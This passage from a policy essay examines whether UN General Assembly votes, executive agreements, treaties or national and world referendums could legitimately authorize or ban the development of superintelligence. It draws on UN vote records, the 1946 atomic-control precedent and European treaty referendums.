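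The compact could still prepare for a treaty by establishing common definitions and regular incident reporting. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. That order has a drawback for authorization, because Parliament would legislate only after ministers had settled the principles with other governments.

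An American-led project would probably start with political agreements like these. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to a summit in India in February 2026, spoke of rejecting global governance in favor of national AI sovereignty (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). An administration with this outlook might still want allies to contribute money, chips and electricity to an American project. It could contract with companies at home, sign memoranda or executive agreements with the allies, and ask Congress for whatever funds and legal powers it lacked. Seeking 67 Senate votes for a treaty would add delay and a serious risk of defeat. Intelsat, the model for Forethought's proposal, also began with interim agreements rather than a permanent treaty.

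The authority such a project would lose depends on which approvals it skipped. An executive agreement backed by a statute could have most of the domestic authority of a treaty. If it had only a president's signature, it would lack legislative consent to its powers, and the next president could easily abandon it. Senate consent would only partly protect against this, since presidents have also left treaties that the Senate approved. Memoranda would be weaker still, because they would give the allies no legal claim if the United States kept the resulting AI for itself. Forethought's plan relies on the allies' shares, votes and physical safeguards to prevent that. Allied governments would therefore have a practical reason to insist on a binding agreement, and their parliaments would have reason to insist on voting on it before any computing power was pooled.

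## Votes and forums of the UN General Assembly

The UN General Assembly is the only place where the governments of all 193 UN members can vote on the same text about AI. A treaty, by contrast, leaves out every state that does not join it, and an American-led project might begin with fewer than ten members. General Assembly votes need no ratification, and in an emergency the Assembly can meet at a day's notice. However, its votes rarely create legal duties.

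### What the Assembly can decide

The Assembly's main power is to recommend. It may discuss almost anything within the scope of the UN Charter and make recommendations to governments or the Security Council, but governments are not legally bound to follow them. Its binding decisions mostly concern the UN itself, such as admitting new members. Under Article 17, in *Chapter IV* of the Charter, it also approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members.

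Each member has one vote. Decisions on "important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and most others need a simple majority. Members who abstain count as not voting. The Charter lists recommendations on international peace and security among the important questions, so a resolution that treated superintelligence as a threat to peace would need two-thirds. One that treated AI as an aid to economic development would normally need only a majority.

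Article 22 lets the Assembly set up subsidiary bodies, such as UNICEF, the children's fund, which it created in 1946. It could also create an AI agency and give it a staff and a budget, but it could not give the agency powers over states that the Assembly itself lacks. In 1956 the Assembly sent a peacekeeping force to Egypt after British and French vetoes had blocked the Security Council. The soldiers could enter because Egypt agreed, and they left in 1967 when Egypt withdrew its consent. AI inspectors sent by the Assembly would likewise need the American or Chinese government's consent to enter a data center.

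Governments would have to amend the UN Charter to give the Assembly power to bind states. Under *Chapter XVIII* of the Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly's members, then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could therefore each block it. The Charter also allows for a conference to review the whole document. The World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions, argues in *Reviving Article 109* that no permanent member can veto the decision to hold one. But all five would still have to ratify any changes the conference recommended.

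Even so, an Assembly vote has swayed the permanent members before. On December 17, 1963, the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven seats to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, the United States and Britain abstained, and only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favor. All five nevertheless ratified the change, and according to the United Nations (1966) the amendment had met the conditions for taking effect by August 31, 1965, about twenty months after the vote. This is probably the best evidence that a large majority can put pressure on great powers. But the five gave up little, because, as the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* explains, substantive decisions still require the agreement of all of them. By contrast, an amendment allowing the Assembly to restrict AI training would take away freedom that the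 two leading AI powers now have.

A vote for a new AI body would therefore normally be an endorsement, in which governments approve of the body without giving it the right to act. The Assembly can authorize things only within its own domain. Because it is entitled to choose its own advisers, it could set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025 and authorize forty experts to write reports, but it could not have authorized them to stop a training run.

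### From consensus to a contested vote

The Assembly's main decisions on AI, listed in the table, give some idea of how much agreement a proposal for centralized control could get.

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 21, 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI (US-led) | No vote | | |
| July 1, 2024 | Access to AI for poorer countries (Chinese-led) | No vote | | |
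| August 26, 2025 | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue (resolution 79/325) | No vote | | |
| November 6, 2025 | Military AI (First Committee) | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| November 6, 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems (First Committee) | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| February 12, 2026 | Appointment of the scientific panel | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance (Second Committee) | 79 | 57 | 47 |

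The First Committee deals with disarmament and the Second with economic questions. Every UN member belongs to both, and the full Assembly votes again on the drafts the committees approve.

The two AI resolutions that the General Assembly adopted in 2024 made few demands of anyone, and neither limited what a company could train. UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes an appeal to close "the digital gap within and between nations", which no government had a reason to oppose. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports that China's resolution urged rich countries to help poorer ones catch up, and that it had American support.

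That September, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN declaration on technology, to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel would publish yearly reviews of existing research, and governments and others would discuss policy in the Dialogue. Talks on the details began in January 2025. By June, negotiators had added an explicit statement that the draft resolution covered only non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly adopted the resolution on August 26, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

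"Adopted without a vote" means only that no government asked for one. At the August meeting, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could also have demanded a vote on the AI text but did not.

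The American position hardened within three months. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in November 2025, alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The new text urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and provided for a three-day meeting in 2026. American diplomats objected that it could be a first step toward a regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". An administration that raised this objection to a three-day meeting is very unlikely to vote for MAGIC or MIRI's ban.

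Votes are common in the First Committee, which passed only 14 of its 63 texts without one that year, by the United Nations' count. The vote of February 12, 2026, was more unusual because it concerned a list of names, the forty experts the Secretary-General had recommended for the scientific panel. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained, objecting only to the Russian nominee, whom it suspected of a conflict of interest.

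The members who voted were nearly unanimous, but 72 of the 193 members cast no vote, so the 117 in favor were about 61% of the membership. Those in favor also did not approve any control over AI. Britain's representative said the panel's legitimacy would depend on its independence and rigor, and urged it to publish its working procedures.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, twenty-two months after governments decided to create it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over sixty ministers. United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* quotes Secretary-General António Guterres warning them of an experiment on societies "without a plan, and without consent".

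The meeting did not produce that consent. Its main product was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and governments did not negotiate it line by line. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise and wide-ranging effects, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights, and the need for cooperation. The co-chairs offered the UN as a "convening platform" but described no agreement on who should be allowed to build advanced AI.

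In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Aneja and Gupta of Digital Futures Lab in India credit the Dialogue with broadening the discussion, noting that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they criticize it for not addressing military uses and for its reluctance to name the companies and governments that cause the harms under discussion. They also point out that the UN lacks the legal authority to turn such talks into enforceable commitments, and that the United States stayed away or took little part. They want the Dialogue to develop mandatory disclosure rules and red lines, which would exceed the mandate governments gave it in 2025, and which some of those governments accepted because it was weak.

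The Dialogue is better suited to consultation. Governments that will never sit on MIRI's Executive Council could use it to question a proposal in public, and some advocates want to add a track for ordinary citizens. Even consultation depends on funding. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Zambia abstained in November partly because nobody had secured funds for the poorest countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027.

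### What 79 states approved

Russia proposed the November 2026 draft. Its content was mild, affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI and supporting the panel and the Dialogue, but 57 states voted against it. EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions, citing the UN's press release. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), an article by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ based on a statement by Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, reports 42. The UN figure is more likely to be right, and the difference did not affect the outcome. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December 2026.

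Russia and its opponents explained the vote differently. Chumakov said that some states opposed giving priority to developing countries and didn't want to record concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. The United States said the draft favored particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it would prejudge a separate UN process on digital policy, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. According to RAPSI, other governments had accused Russia during the talks of quoting selectively from the Geneva co-chairs' summary. The danger with an unnegotiated summary is that any government can later present it as a record of what everyone agreed.

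The European Union had welcomed the panel in February but objected in November to a resolution supporting it. Russia had written the resolution, so the objection does not necessarily mean that the EU had changed its view of the panel. States in the Assembly vote on a proposal partly according to their opinion of its sponsor, and this would hurt a plan for centralized AI governance whichever great power introduced it. Brazil and Kenya, for example, might like the substance of an American text but still hesitate to help the United States consolidate its lead.

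Governments have agreed on texts about access, research and discussion, but they have never voted on a training limit or a monopoly, so their views on those remain unknown. The record therefore provides little evidence that a world consensus on controlling AI already exists.

### Counting states and counting people

Tuvalu has fewer than 10,000 inhabitants and India has 1.46 billion, but each has one vote in the General Assembly. If all 193 members vote, a two-thirds majority requires 129 of them, and 65 can block it. By the United Nations' population estimates for 2025, those states could contain only a small share of the world's people.

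| Group of UN members | Population (millions) | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 129 least populous (enough to pass) | about 720 | 8.7% |
| 64 most populous (too few to block) | about 7,470 | 91% |
| 65 least populous (enough to block) | about 78 | 0.9% |

The remaining fraction of a percent live in places that are not UN members, such as Taiwan. In principle, then, a two-thirds majority could come from countries with slightly fewer people in total than the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI, which have 9.3% of the world's population. That total could be even smaller when fewer states vote. In February 2026, 119 members voted for or against, so 80 votes would have made two-thirds, and the 80 least populous members have less than 2% of the world's people.

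These are extreme cases, because states do not form coalitions by size. The November 2026 vote is a fairer test. Press reports identify twelve of the 79 supporters, including Russia. EconoTimes mentions Mexico, and *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper Парламентская газета, lists China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar, along with the co-sponsors Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The identifiable opponents are the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Norway, Paraguay and the European Union, whose 27 members are assumed here to have voted together.

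| | States identified | Population (millions) | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 12 of 79 | 3,649 | 44% |
| Against | 36 of 57 | 1,083 | 13% |

The draft won 58% of the votes that states cast for or against it, too few for a two-thirds majority if it had needed one. If votes had been weighted by population, it would almost certainly have passed two-thirds. Even if the 67 unidentified supporting states had no people, the 21 unidentified opposing states would have needed a combined population of more than 740 million to keep it below two-thirds.

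India and China account for 2,880 million of the identified supporters' 3,649 million people, and without them the identified opponents would have more people. Counting only electoral democracies, as Buchanan and Keohane's standard suggests, leaves India, Brazil and Mexico in support, with about 1,809 million people against the opponents' 1,083 million. But that lead depends almost entirely on how India's government instructed its diplomats.

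Weighting votes by budget contributions reverses the result, because the identified opponents' assessed contributions make up more than half of the UN's regular budget. Richard Hudson, an American peace campaigner, proposed a "binding triad", under which Assembly resolutions would bind states if they won large majorities of members, of world population and of budget contributions. Neither microstates nor two giant states could then decide alone. But this would require amending the UN Charter, and a proposal on AI would need the support of the United States and its allies to pass the budget test.

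Counting states or people doesn't measure who can build advanced AI. The five states that opposed the military AI resolution in November 2025 have 542 million people, or 6.6% of the world's population, but one of them is home to most of the leading AI companies.

### The precedent of atomic energy

The Assembly has faced a similar problem before. Its first resolution, adopted unanimously on January 24, 1946, created a commission to propose how to control atomic energy and eliminate atomic weapons. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had settled the terms in Moscow a month earlier, and their agreement mattered more than the vote. The commission consisted of the members of the Security Council plus Canada, and on security matters it answered to the Council rather than the Assembly.

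Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan to the commission in June. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs, and would license and inspect the rest. No state could use a veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. MAGIC resembles this plan more closely than it resembles any existing institution.

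The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before controls, and it refused to give up the veto. The United States did not want to disarm based only on a promise, while the Soviet Union did not want to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own program while the United States kept a monopoly. In December 1946 the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council then made no progress.

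On November 4, 1948, the Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with only the Soviet Union and its allies at the UN opposed. Although 87% of the votes cast supported a specific plan to put a dangerous technology under one international body, the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb less than ten months after the vote.

| Date | Step | Time since first resolution |
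|---|---|---|
| January 1946 | Assembly creates the commission | |
| June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan | 5 months |
| November 1948 | Assembly endorses the plan, 40 to 6 | 2 years 9 months |
| December 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes a new agency | 7 years 10 months |
| December 1954 | Assembly endorses the new agency unanimously | 8 years 10 months |
| October 1956 | Conference of 81 states approves its statute | 10 years 9 months |
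| July 1957 | Statute enters into force | 11 years 6 months |

The International Atomic Energy Agency that eventually emerged was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed. It promoted peaceful nuclear technology and checked that countries did not use the help they received to make weapons. It owned no mines or bomb factories, and the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. Setting it up took about three years and eight months from Eisenhower's speech to the Assembly. Much of that time was spent drafting the statute, first among a few Western governments and later with the Soviet Union and India as well.

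In both 1946 and 1954, the Assembly's endorsement led to an institution because the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to take part. In 1948 the Assembly endorsed a stronger body, but one of the two had refused. These cases suggest that a majority in the Assembly cannot replace agreement between the main rivals. Negotiations were also slow, taking more than three years even though negotiators gave up the most ambitious part of the plan.

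No country has a monopoly on AI like the one the United States had on nuclear weapons in 1946, so China might see a bargain as more equal. But private companies own the leading AI systems, and the US government would have to restrain its own industry before it could promise much to other countries.

### What an endorsement would be worth

The General Assembly can claim to speak for the world mainly because it includes nearly every country. Under MIRI's draft, Indonesia could join the treaty without gaining a vote in the Executive Council, and under Intelsat for AGI it could receive a share of the profits. In the Assembly, it could vote on whether either arrangement should exist, propose amendments, and make the founders defend their plan in public. This matters because, by Buchanan and Keohane's standard, outsiders should be able to contest an institution's aims.

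Defenders of the Assembly can justify the extra weight it gives small states. Tuvalu, for example, has no army or chip industry to bargain with, so an equal vote is one of its few protections against stronger countries. This is a good reason to give small states a way to object, but a weaker one for letting 129 governments with 9% of the world's people transfer power over the other 91%.

An Assembly vote is also weaker evidence of popular consent than ratification can be. Ambassadors vote on instructions from their foreign ministries, usually without a debate in parliament, and elected legislatures have no chance to reject the decision. As with treaties, unelected governments count the same as elected ones, so even a unanimous vote would not show what citizens thought.

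In practice, the states building frontier AI can ignore a General Assembly vote, as the nuclear powers have ignored the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A conference convened by the Assembly adopted that treaty in 2017 by 122 votes to 1. It is in force and has more than seventy parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. A similar majority for a ban on superintelligence would put some pressure on the United States and China, and domestic campaigners could cite it, but training runs could continue.

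The objection is much weaker when the leading AI states have already reached an agreement and want others to accept it. Suppose the United States and China had signed MIRI's draft, or the nine founders had agreed on Intelsat for AGI, and then asked the Assembly for its support. The Assembly would not be trying to coerce the strongest states, and the question would be what its approval added.

An Assembly vote would add little legal force to a treaty, because the treaty's members would already be bound by it and other states still would not be. Assembly resolutions can serve as evidence that states regard a rule as customary law, but the International Court of Justice set a demanding test in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges found that resolutions condemning those weapons did not establish a legal ban, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. A vote of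 79 to 57, for example, would easily fail that test. The Assembly also could not make it lawful to bomb a data center in a country that had not joined the treaty.

The General Assembly could, however, ask the Court whether such an attack would be lawful. The nuclear opinion came from such a request and took about nineteen months. An advisory opinion does not bind states, but a clear one would matter to governments deciding whether to join a treaty that provided for strikes. The request would be a risk for MIRI's supporters, since the Court might well reject their reading of self-defense.

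The political gain could be larger. If 150 governments, including most of those outside the project, voted for a text that named the body, listed its powers and set an end date, they could not easily claim later that it had been imposed on them. In return for those votes, founders would probably have to offer guaranteed access to medical and scientific benefits, seats on the governing board or limits on the use of force. These concessions might benefit outsiders more than the vote itself. But founders could also trade chips or aid for support, and votes obtained that way would be weak evidence that governments thought the project legitimate.

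An endorsement could also create a lasting duty for an AI project to explain its actions. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports to the Assembly every year, although the Assembly does not run it. An AI project could do the same, publishing enough about its safety record, finances and distribution of benefits for outsiders to question it. Outsiders could not dismiss its managers, but they could regularly compare its conduct with its promises.

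All of this depends on the founders consulting the Assembly while their agreement is still a draft, so that member states can change the terms on which the project will treat them. Once the agreement is signed, other governments can only accept it or complain. The Dialogue's meeting in New York in May 2027 would be a natural place to present a draft, and the Assembly could vote soon afterwards, but no group of governments has yet produced one.

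## National and global referendums

In a referendum, citizens vote on a public question themselves instead of leaving it to legislators or diplomats. When a government ratifies a treaty or supports a UN resolution, its people can still object that nobody asked them, and a referendum answers that objection more directly than any other mechanism. Many governments have held national referendums on treaties. Campaigners have proposed a worldwide referendum since the 1970s, but none has taken place.

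### Electorate, question, majority and effect

The organizers of a referendum have to decide who may vote, what to ask, how large a majority is needed, and what the result will require. Any of these choices can determine the outcome. In 1979, 51.6% of those voting in Scotland supported a Scottish assembly. But the British Parliament had also required yes votes from 40% of all registered voters, and only 33% had voted yes. Scotland did not get its own parliament until 1999.

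Deciding who can vote can be the hardest part of organizing a referendum. The UN sent a mission to Western Sahara in 1991 to hold a vote on whether the territory would become independent or join Morocco. The vote has still not taken place, largely because the two sides could not agree on who was eligible.

Unlike a referendum, a petition counts only supporters. According to WFMD, more than 1,000 residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, signed one after a company announced a $15 billion AI campus there. Their signatures put a measure on the ballot, where opponents could vote too. An opinion poll also counts opponents, but it has no legal effect.

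Some rulers also stage votes they do not intend to lose, which critics often call plebiscites. In December 1977, after the UN General Assembly condemned Chile's human rights record, the dictator Augusto Pinochet gave Chileans two weeks' notice of a vote on whether they supported him against "international aggression". The vote had no electoral register, and the government reported that about three-quarters had voted yes. In 1988 Pinochet held another vote, with a register, television time for the opposition and an independent parallel count, and lost by 56% to 44%.

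### National votes on treaties

European votes provide most of the evidence on how referendums affect international commitments.

| Vote | Date | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, joining the UN | March 1986 | 76% no | 51% |
| Ireland, Treaty of Nice | June 2001 | 54% no | 35% |
| Switzerland, joining the UN | March 2002 | 55% yes | 58% |
| Ireland, Treaty of Nice | October 2002 | 63% yes | 49% |
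| France, EU constitution | May 2005 | 55% no | 69% |
| Netherlands, EU constitution | June 2005 | 62% no | 63% |
| Ireland, Treaty of Lisbon | June 2008 | 53% no | 53% |
| Ireland, Treaty of Lisbon | October 2009 | 67% yes | 59% |

EU treaties take effect only if every member state ratifies them, so voters in one country can block a treaty for all the others. Spanish voters had already approved the EU constitution with 77% of the vote when French and Dutch voters rejected it. The Dutch vote was only advisory, but the government respected it. Governments then put most of the constitution's content into the Treaty of Lisbon, which the French and Dutch parliaments approved without another referendum. Ireland did hold a referendum, and the no side won by about 110,000 votes, holding up a treaty that covered nearly 500 million people. Lisbon took effect in December 2009, four and a half years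 after the French vote.

If an AI treaty had an entry-into-force rule like the Montreal Protocol's, a no vote in Ireland would keep only Ireland out. But the treaty would still need the United States and China, and neither has ever held a national referendum. Of the nine founders Forethought proposes for Intelsat for AGI, the United States and Japan have never held one, and Germany has held none since 1949. These three countries have 72% of the founders' combined population, so referendums in only the other six would leave most of that population without a vote.

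Critics of the Irish votes complain that governments repeat a referendum only when they lose. A government that can repeat a vote until it wins has a large advantage. If a proposal has a 40% chance of winning any one vote, and the chances are independent, its chance of winning at least once is 64% (1 − 0.6²) with two attempts and 78% with three.

The Irish figures are more favorable to repeat votes than this suggests. Between the two votes on Nice, no votes barely changed, from about 529,000 to 535,000, while yes votes doubled from 453,000 to 906,000, mainly because turnout rose. Irish voters also received concessions after first voting no. For the second Nice vote, the government added a ban on joining an EU common defense without another referendum. Before the second Lisbon vote, it won guarantees on taxation, neutrality and abortion, and a promise that each country would keep its own member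 of the European Commission.

A second vote is therefore easier to defend if the terms have changed. Fairness would also require letting opponents seek another vote after a yes. Voters who changed their minds could lift MIRI's ban, but a later no might come too late if MAGIC had already built a superintelligence.

Referendums can be held quickly. Ireland first voted on the Nice Treaty about three months after governments signed it, and on the Lisbon Treaty after six months. Long delays occur when voters reject a proposal. Ireland took sixteen months to reverse each rejection, and Switzerland took sixteen years to reverse its vote against joining the UN.

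### The argument for a world referendum

Several writers have proposed votes that cross borders. Jim Stark, a Canadian peace campaigner, founded Operation Dismantle in 1977 to seek a world referendum on nuclear disarmament, and in *Rescue Plan for Planet Earth* (2008) proposed another on creating an elected world parliament. The political theorist David Held (1995), in *Democracy and the Global Order*, wanted referendums whose electorates would match the reach of each issue. Neither was writing about superintelligence, but their arguments suggest a case for a world vote on it:

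1. Everyone affected by a decision about superintelligence is entitled to vote on it.
2. A fair vote can be held in every state.
3. Voters can approve a complex regime by answering yes or no.
4. The result obliges those who were outvoted.
5. A yes vote in a world referendum would therefore authorize a body to control advanced AI.

Philosophers disagree about whether being affected by a decision entitles someone to vote on it. Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, because nobody can tell in advance whom a decision will affect. Robert Nozick gives a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which a woman's choice among four suitors may matter enormously to all of them, but none of them has a right to vote on it.

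Nozick's example works because the choice is the woman's to make. An AI company has no comparable right to expose strangers to a serious risk of death. A body like MIRI's would also give orders to people everywhere, and being subject to its orders is a stronger reason to have a vote than being affected by it. An entitlement to vote is therefore more plausible for superintelligence than for most questions. However, it also extends to people who could not take part, including about 2.4 billion people under 18 and everyone not yet born.

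Not every state can currently hold a fair vote. In its report on 2024, Freedom House, an American nonprofit that rates political rights, classed 59 of 195 countries, with about 40% of the world's population, as "not free". V-Dem, an academic project that uses different criteria, put the share of people living in autocracies at 72%, partly because it counts India as an autocracy.

A government that controlled its own count could distort the worldwide result. China has roughly 1.1 billion adults, and the rest of the world has about 4.7 billion. If Beijing reported 95% turnout with 99% voting yes, and turnout elsewhere was 60%, the proposal would win a worldwide majority with the support of only 32% of voters outside China. If Beijing instead reported 99% voting no, the proposal would need about 68% support elsewhere.

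To address the problem of undemocratic states, Held proposed starting with an assembly of democratic ones. A referendum could also start in democratic states, but its organizers could no longer claim to speak for everyone. Stark's campaign began collecting votes online without waiting for governments. This avoids ballot-rigging by officials, but volunteers cannot easily check that each voter is a real person voting once, and more than two billion people are still offline.

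Switzerland has a better safeguard. Joining the UN required a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, the regions that make up the country, and in 2002 the cantons approved it by only 12 to 11. A world referendum could require a majority of all votes and also majorities in most of the countries where observers judged the vote fair. Even if Beijing added a billion false yes votes, it could not pass a proposal alone, though it could still defeat one with false no votes.

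### Whether yes or no is enough

The French government mailed voters the text of the EU constitution, which ran to hundreds of articles. Many voters based their choice partly on other things, such as their opinion of President Jacques Chirac or of Turkey joining the EU. After Ireland first rejected the Treaty of Lisbon, 22% of no voters told an EU survey that they had voted no because they did not know enough about the treaty. Few voters would read an AI treaty either. They could take advice from parties and experts they trusted, as legislators do, but a single yes-or-no answer would still combine their views on several powers.

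A single referendum might propose banning private training of advanced AI, letting one international body build it, and allowing force against states that refused to comply. If the electorate consisted of three equal groups, and each supported two of these measures but objected to a different third one strongly enough to vote no, every voter would reject the package even though two-thirds supported each measure. Voters with other preferences might instead accept a power they dislike in order to get the rest.

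New Zealand reduced this problem by voting twice on its electoral system. In 1992, 85% of voters voted to replace the existing system, and 71% chose a form of proportional representation from four alternatives. Parliament then wrote a detailed law, and 54% approved it in a binding vote in 1993. The fall in support suggests that a large majority for a principle should not count as consent to a particular plan.

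A world electorate could likewise vote first on whether to ban superintelligence, permit one body to build it, or do neither. Negotiators would draft the terms of the chosen regime, and voters would accept or reject them in a second vote. That ballot could focus on who would hold power, how to remove them and when their mandate would end. Voters, like legislators, can judge these questions without technical expertise. But two votes would take longer than one, and might leave no regime in place during the most dangerous period.

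### Why the losers should accept the result

Scharpf's doubt about majority rule without a shared identity applies strongly to a world vote, in which people in other countries could outvote Americans on a ban that would hurt American companies most. The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and International Institutions*, argues that majority rule has authority when people have roughly equal stakes in a set of common decisions over time. Within a country, someone who loses a vote on taxes may win the next one on schools, but the losers of a single world referendum would have no later vote to win.

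If superintelligence could kill everyone, people's stakes in it would be closer to equal than their stakes in trade or migration. Leaving the decision to companies would also overrule people. If 70% of the world wanted a ban and developers went ahead, the majority would bear a risk it had no say in. So the outvoted minority has no obvious claim to a veto, though it does have a claim to protection, such as compensation for lost industries and limits on the new body's powers. Held would similarly restrain majorities through rights that international courts could enforce.

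The result of a world referendum would have no legal force unless states had agreed to honor it. No existing treaty makes such a vote binding, so governments would first have to negotiate one, and the United States would have to promise to accept a decision in which its citizens had less than 5% of the votes. A world referendum could therefore add popular consent to a treaty but could not replace one.

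### The size and timing of a world vote

About 5.8 billion people are 18 or over. India's 2024 general election, the largest ever held, had 969 million registered voters. A global referendum would need roughly six times as many staff and polling stations as India's election did.

| | India, 2024 | World, at the same ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible voters | 969 million | 5.8 billion |
| Polling stations | 1.05 million | 6.3 million |
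| Election and security staff | 15 million | 90 million |

At an illustrative $5 per voter, a global referendum would cost $29 billion, roughly eight times the UN's annual regular budget but much less than companies spend on AI data centers. Most countries already have voter registers and trained election staff that organizers could use. But Eritrea has held no national election since it became independent in 1993, and Saudi Arabia does not elect a national legislature. A fair vote in either country would also require political change.

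India spread its voting over six weeks, partly so that security forces could move between regions. Indonesia held its 2024 election for about 205 million registered voters on one day, but its law requires preparations to begin at least twenty months earlier. On Indonesia's schedule, a world vote would take place in August 2028 if an organizer had started on December 5, 2026, with a finished question, money and every government's cooperation. No such organizer exists, and negotiating the question and the rules could easily take another year or two. Late 2029 would therefore be optimistic, and many forecasters expect AI to automate AI research well before then.

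The UN has worked much faster on a small scale. In 1999 it organized East Timor's vote on independence from Indonesia less than four months after the agreement to hold one. About 450,000 people registered, and 78.5% of voters chose independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed many people and destroyed much of the territory's infrastructure. Organizers of a world vote would also have to protect voters after the count, including where the government opposed the result.

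In *Strengthening the Citizens' Role in International Organizations* (2006), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer proposed a cheaper arrangement, in which randomly selected citizens would vote on international questions for everyone else. This would save most of the time and money, but people who were not selected would have no vote. Simultaneous national referendums in willing countries are more realistic. They could use existing election offices, and each country's result could bind its own government under its own law.

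### AI in the campaign

AI is also changing how campaigners put questions on the ballot and win votes. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026), an article by a political scientist in Chile, argues that AI will make citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent because it can draft laws, help collect signatures and tailor messages to individual voters. David Altman generally supports such votes as a "safety valve" for public discontent, but fears that AI will weaken the debate and civic organizations they depend on.

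Altman imagines a European country in 2029 in which a secretly funded AI system finds public anger over immigration, drafts an initiative for mass deportations and directs volunteers to likely supporters. The system collects the required signatures within days. Accounts posing as mothers, soldiers and factory workers then argue for the measure in thousands of online forums, and it passes with 58% of the vote.

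Altman gives only weak evidence that AI has already swung votes. One example is a fake recording of a candidate discussing vote-rigging, which circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election, but Altman says only that it potentially affected the result. Altman also claims that similar dynamics were present in the 2016 Brexit vote, although AI could not yet write convincing messages then. Current systems, however, could do most of what Altman describes.

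Signature requirements are especially vulnerable to AI. Swiss campaigners must collect 100,000 signatures in eighteen months to force a vote on a constitutional amendment, as supporters of UN membership did before the 2002 referendum. The effort helps to show that an idea has organized support. If AI makes signatures easy to collect, the same number will be weaker evidence of that support, and officials may need to raise the threshold or require people to sign in person. Faster signature collection would barely speed up a world referendum, since most of the delay comes from negotiation, registration and polling.

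A referendum on superintelligence would add a conflict of interest. Voters might ask an AI assistant to explain the proposal, and the company that made the assistant would stand to lose its main business if they voted yes. Altman recommends watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms. Audits seem the most useful here, because election officials could ask each major assistant the same questions about the ballot, in many languages, and publish the errors. Watermarks would be easier to evade, since campaigners could use models that do not add them. Reliable AI tools could also help voters by translating a treaty and answering questions about it, which is part of what Altman calls "Augmented Deliberation".

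### Bloomington and the voters who come later

A proposal in Bloomington, Indiana, a city of about 80,000 people, raises the question of how far one electorate may bind later ones. In June 2026 the city council unanimously passed a non-binding resolution, *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which called for a moratorium on AGI development. In October, councilmember Dave Rollo proposed an ordinance that would ban superintelligence in the city and require a vote of 95% of voters to undo the ban.

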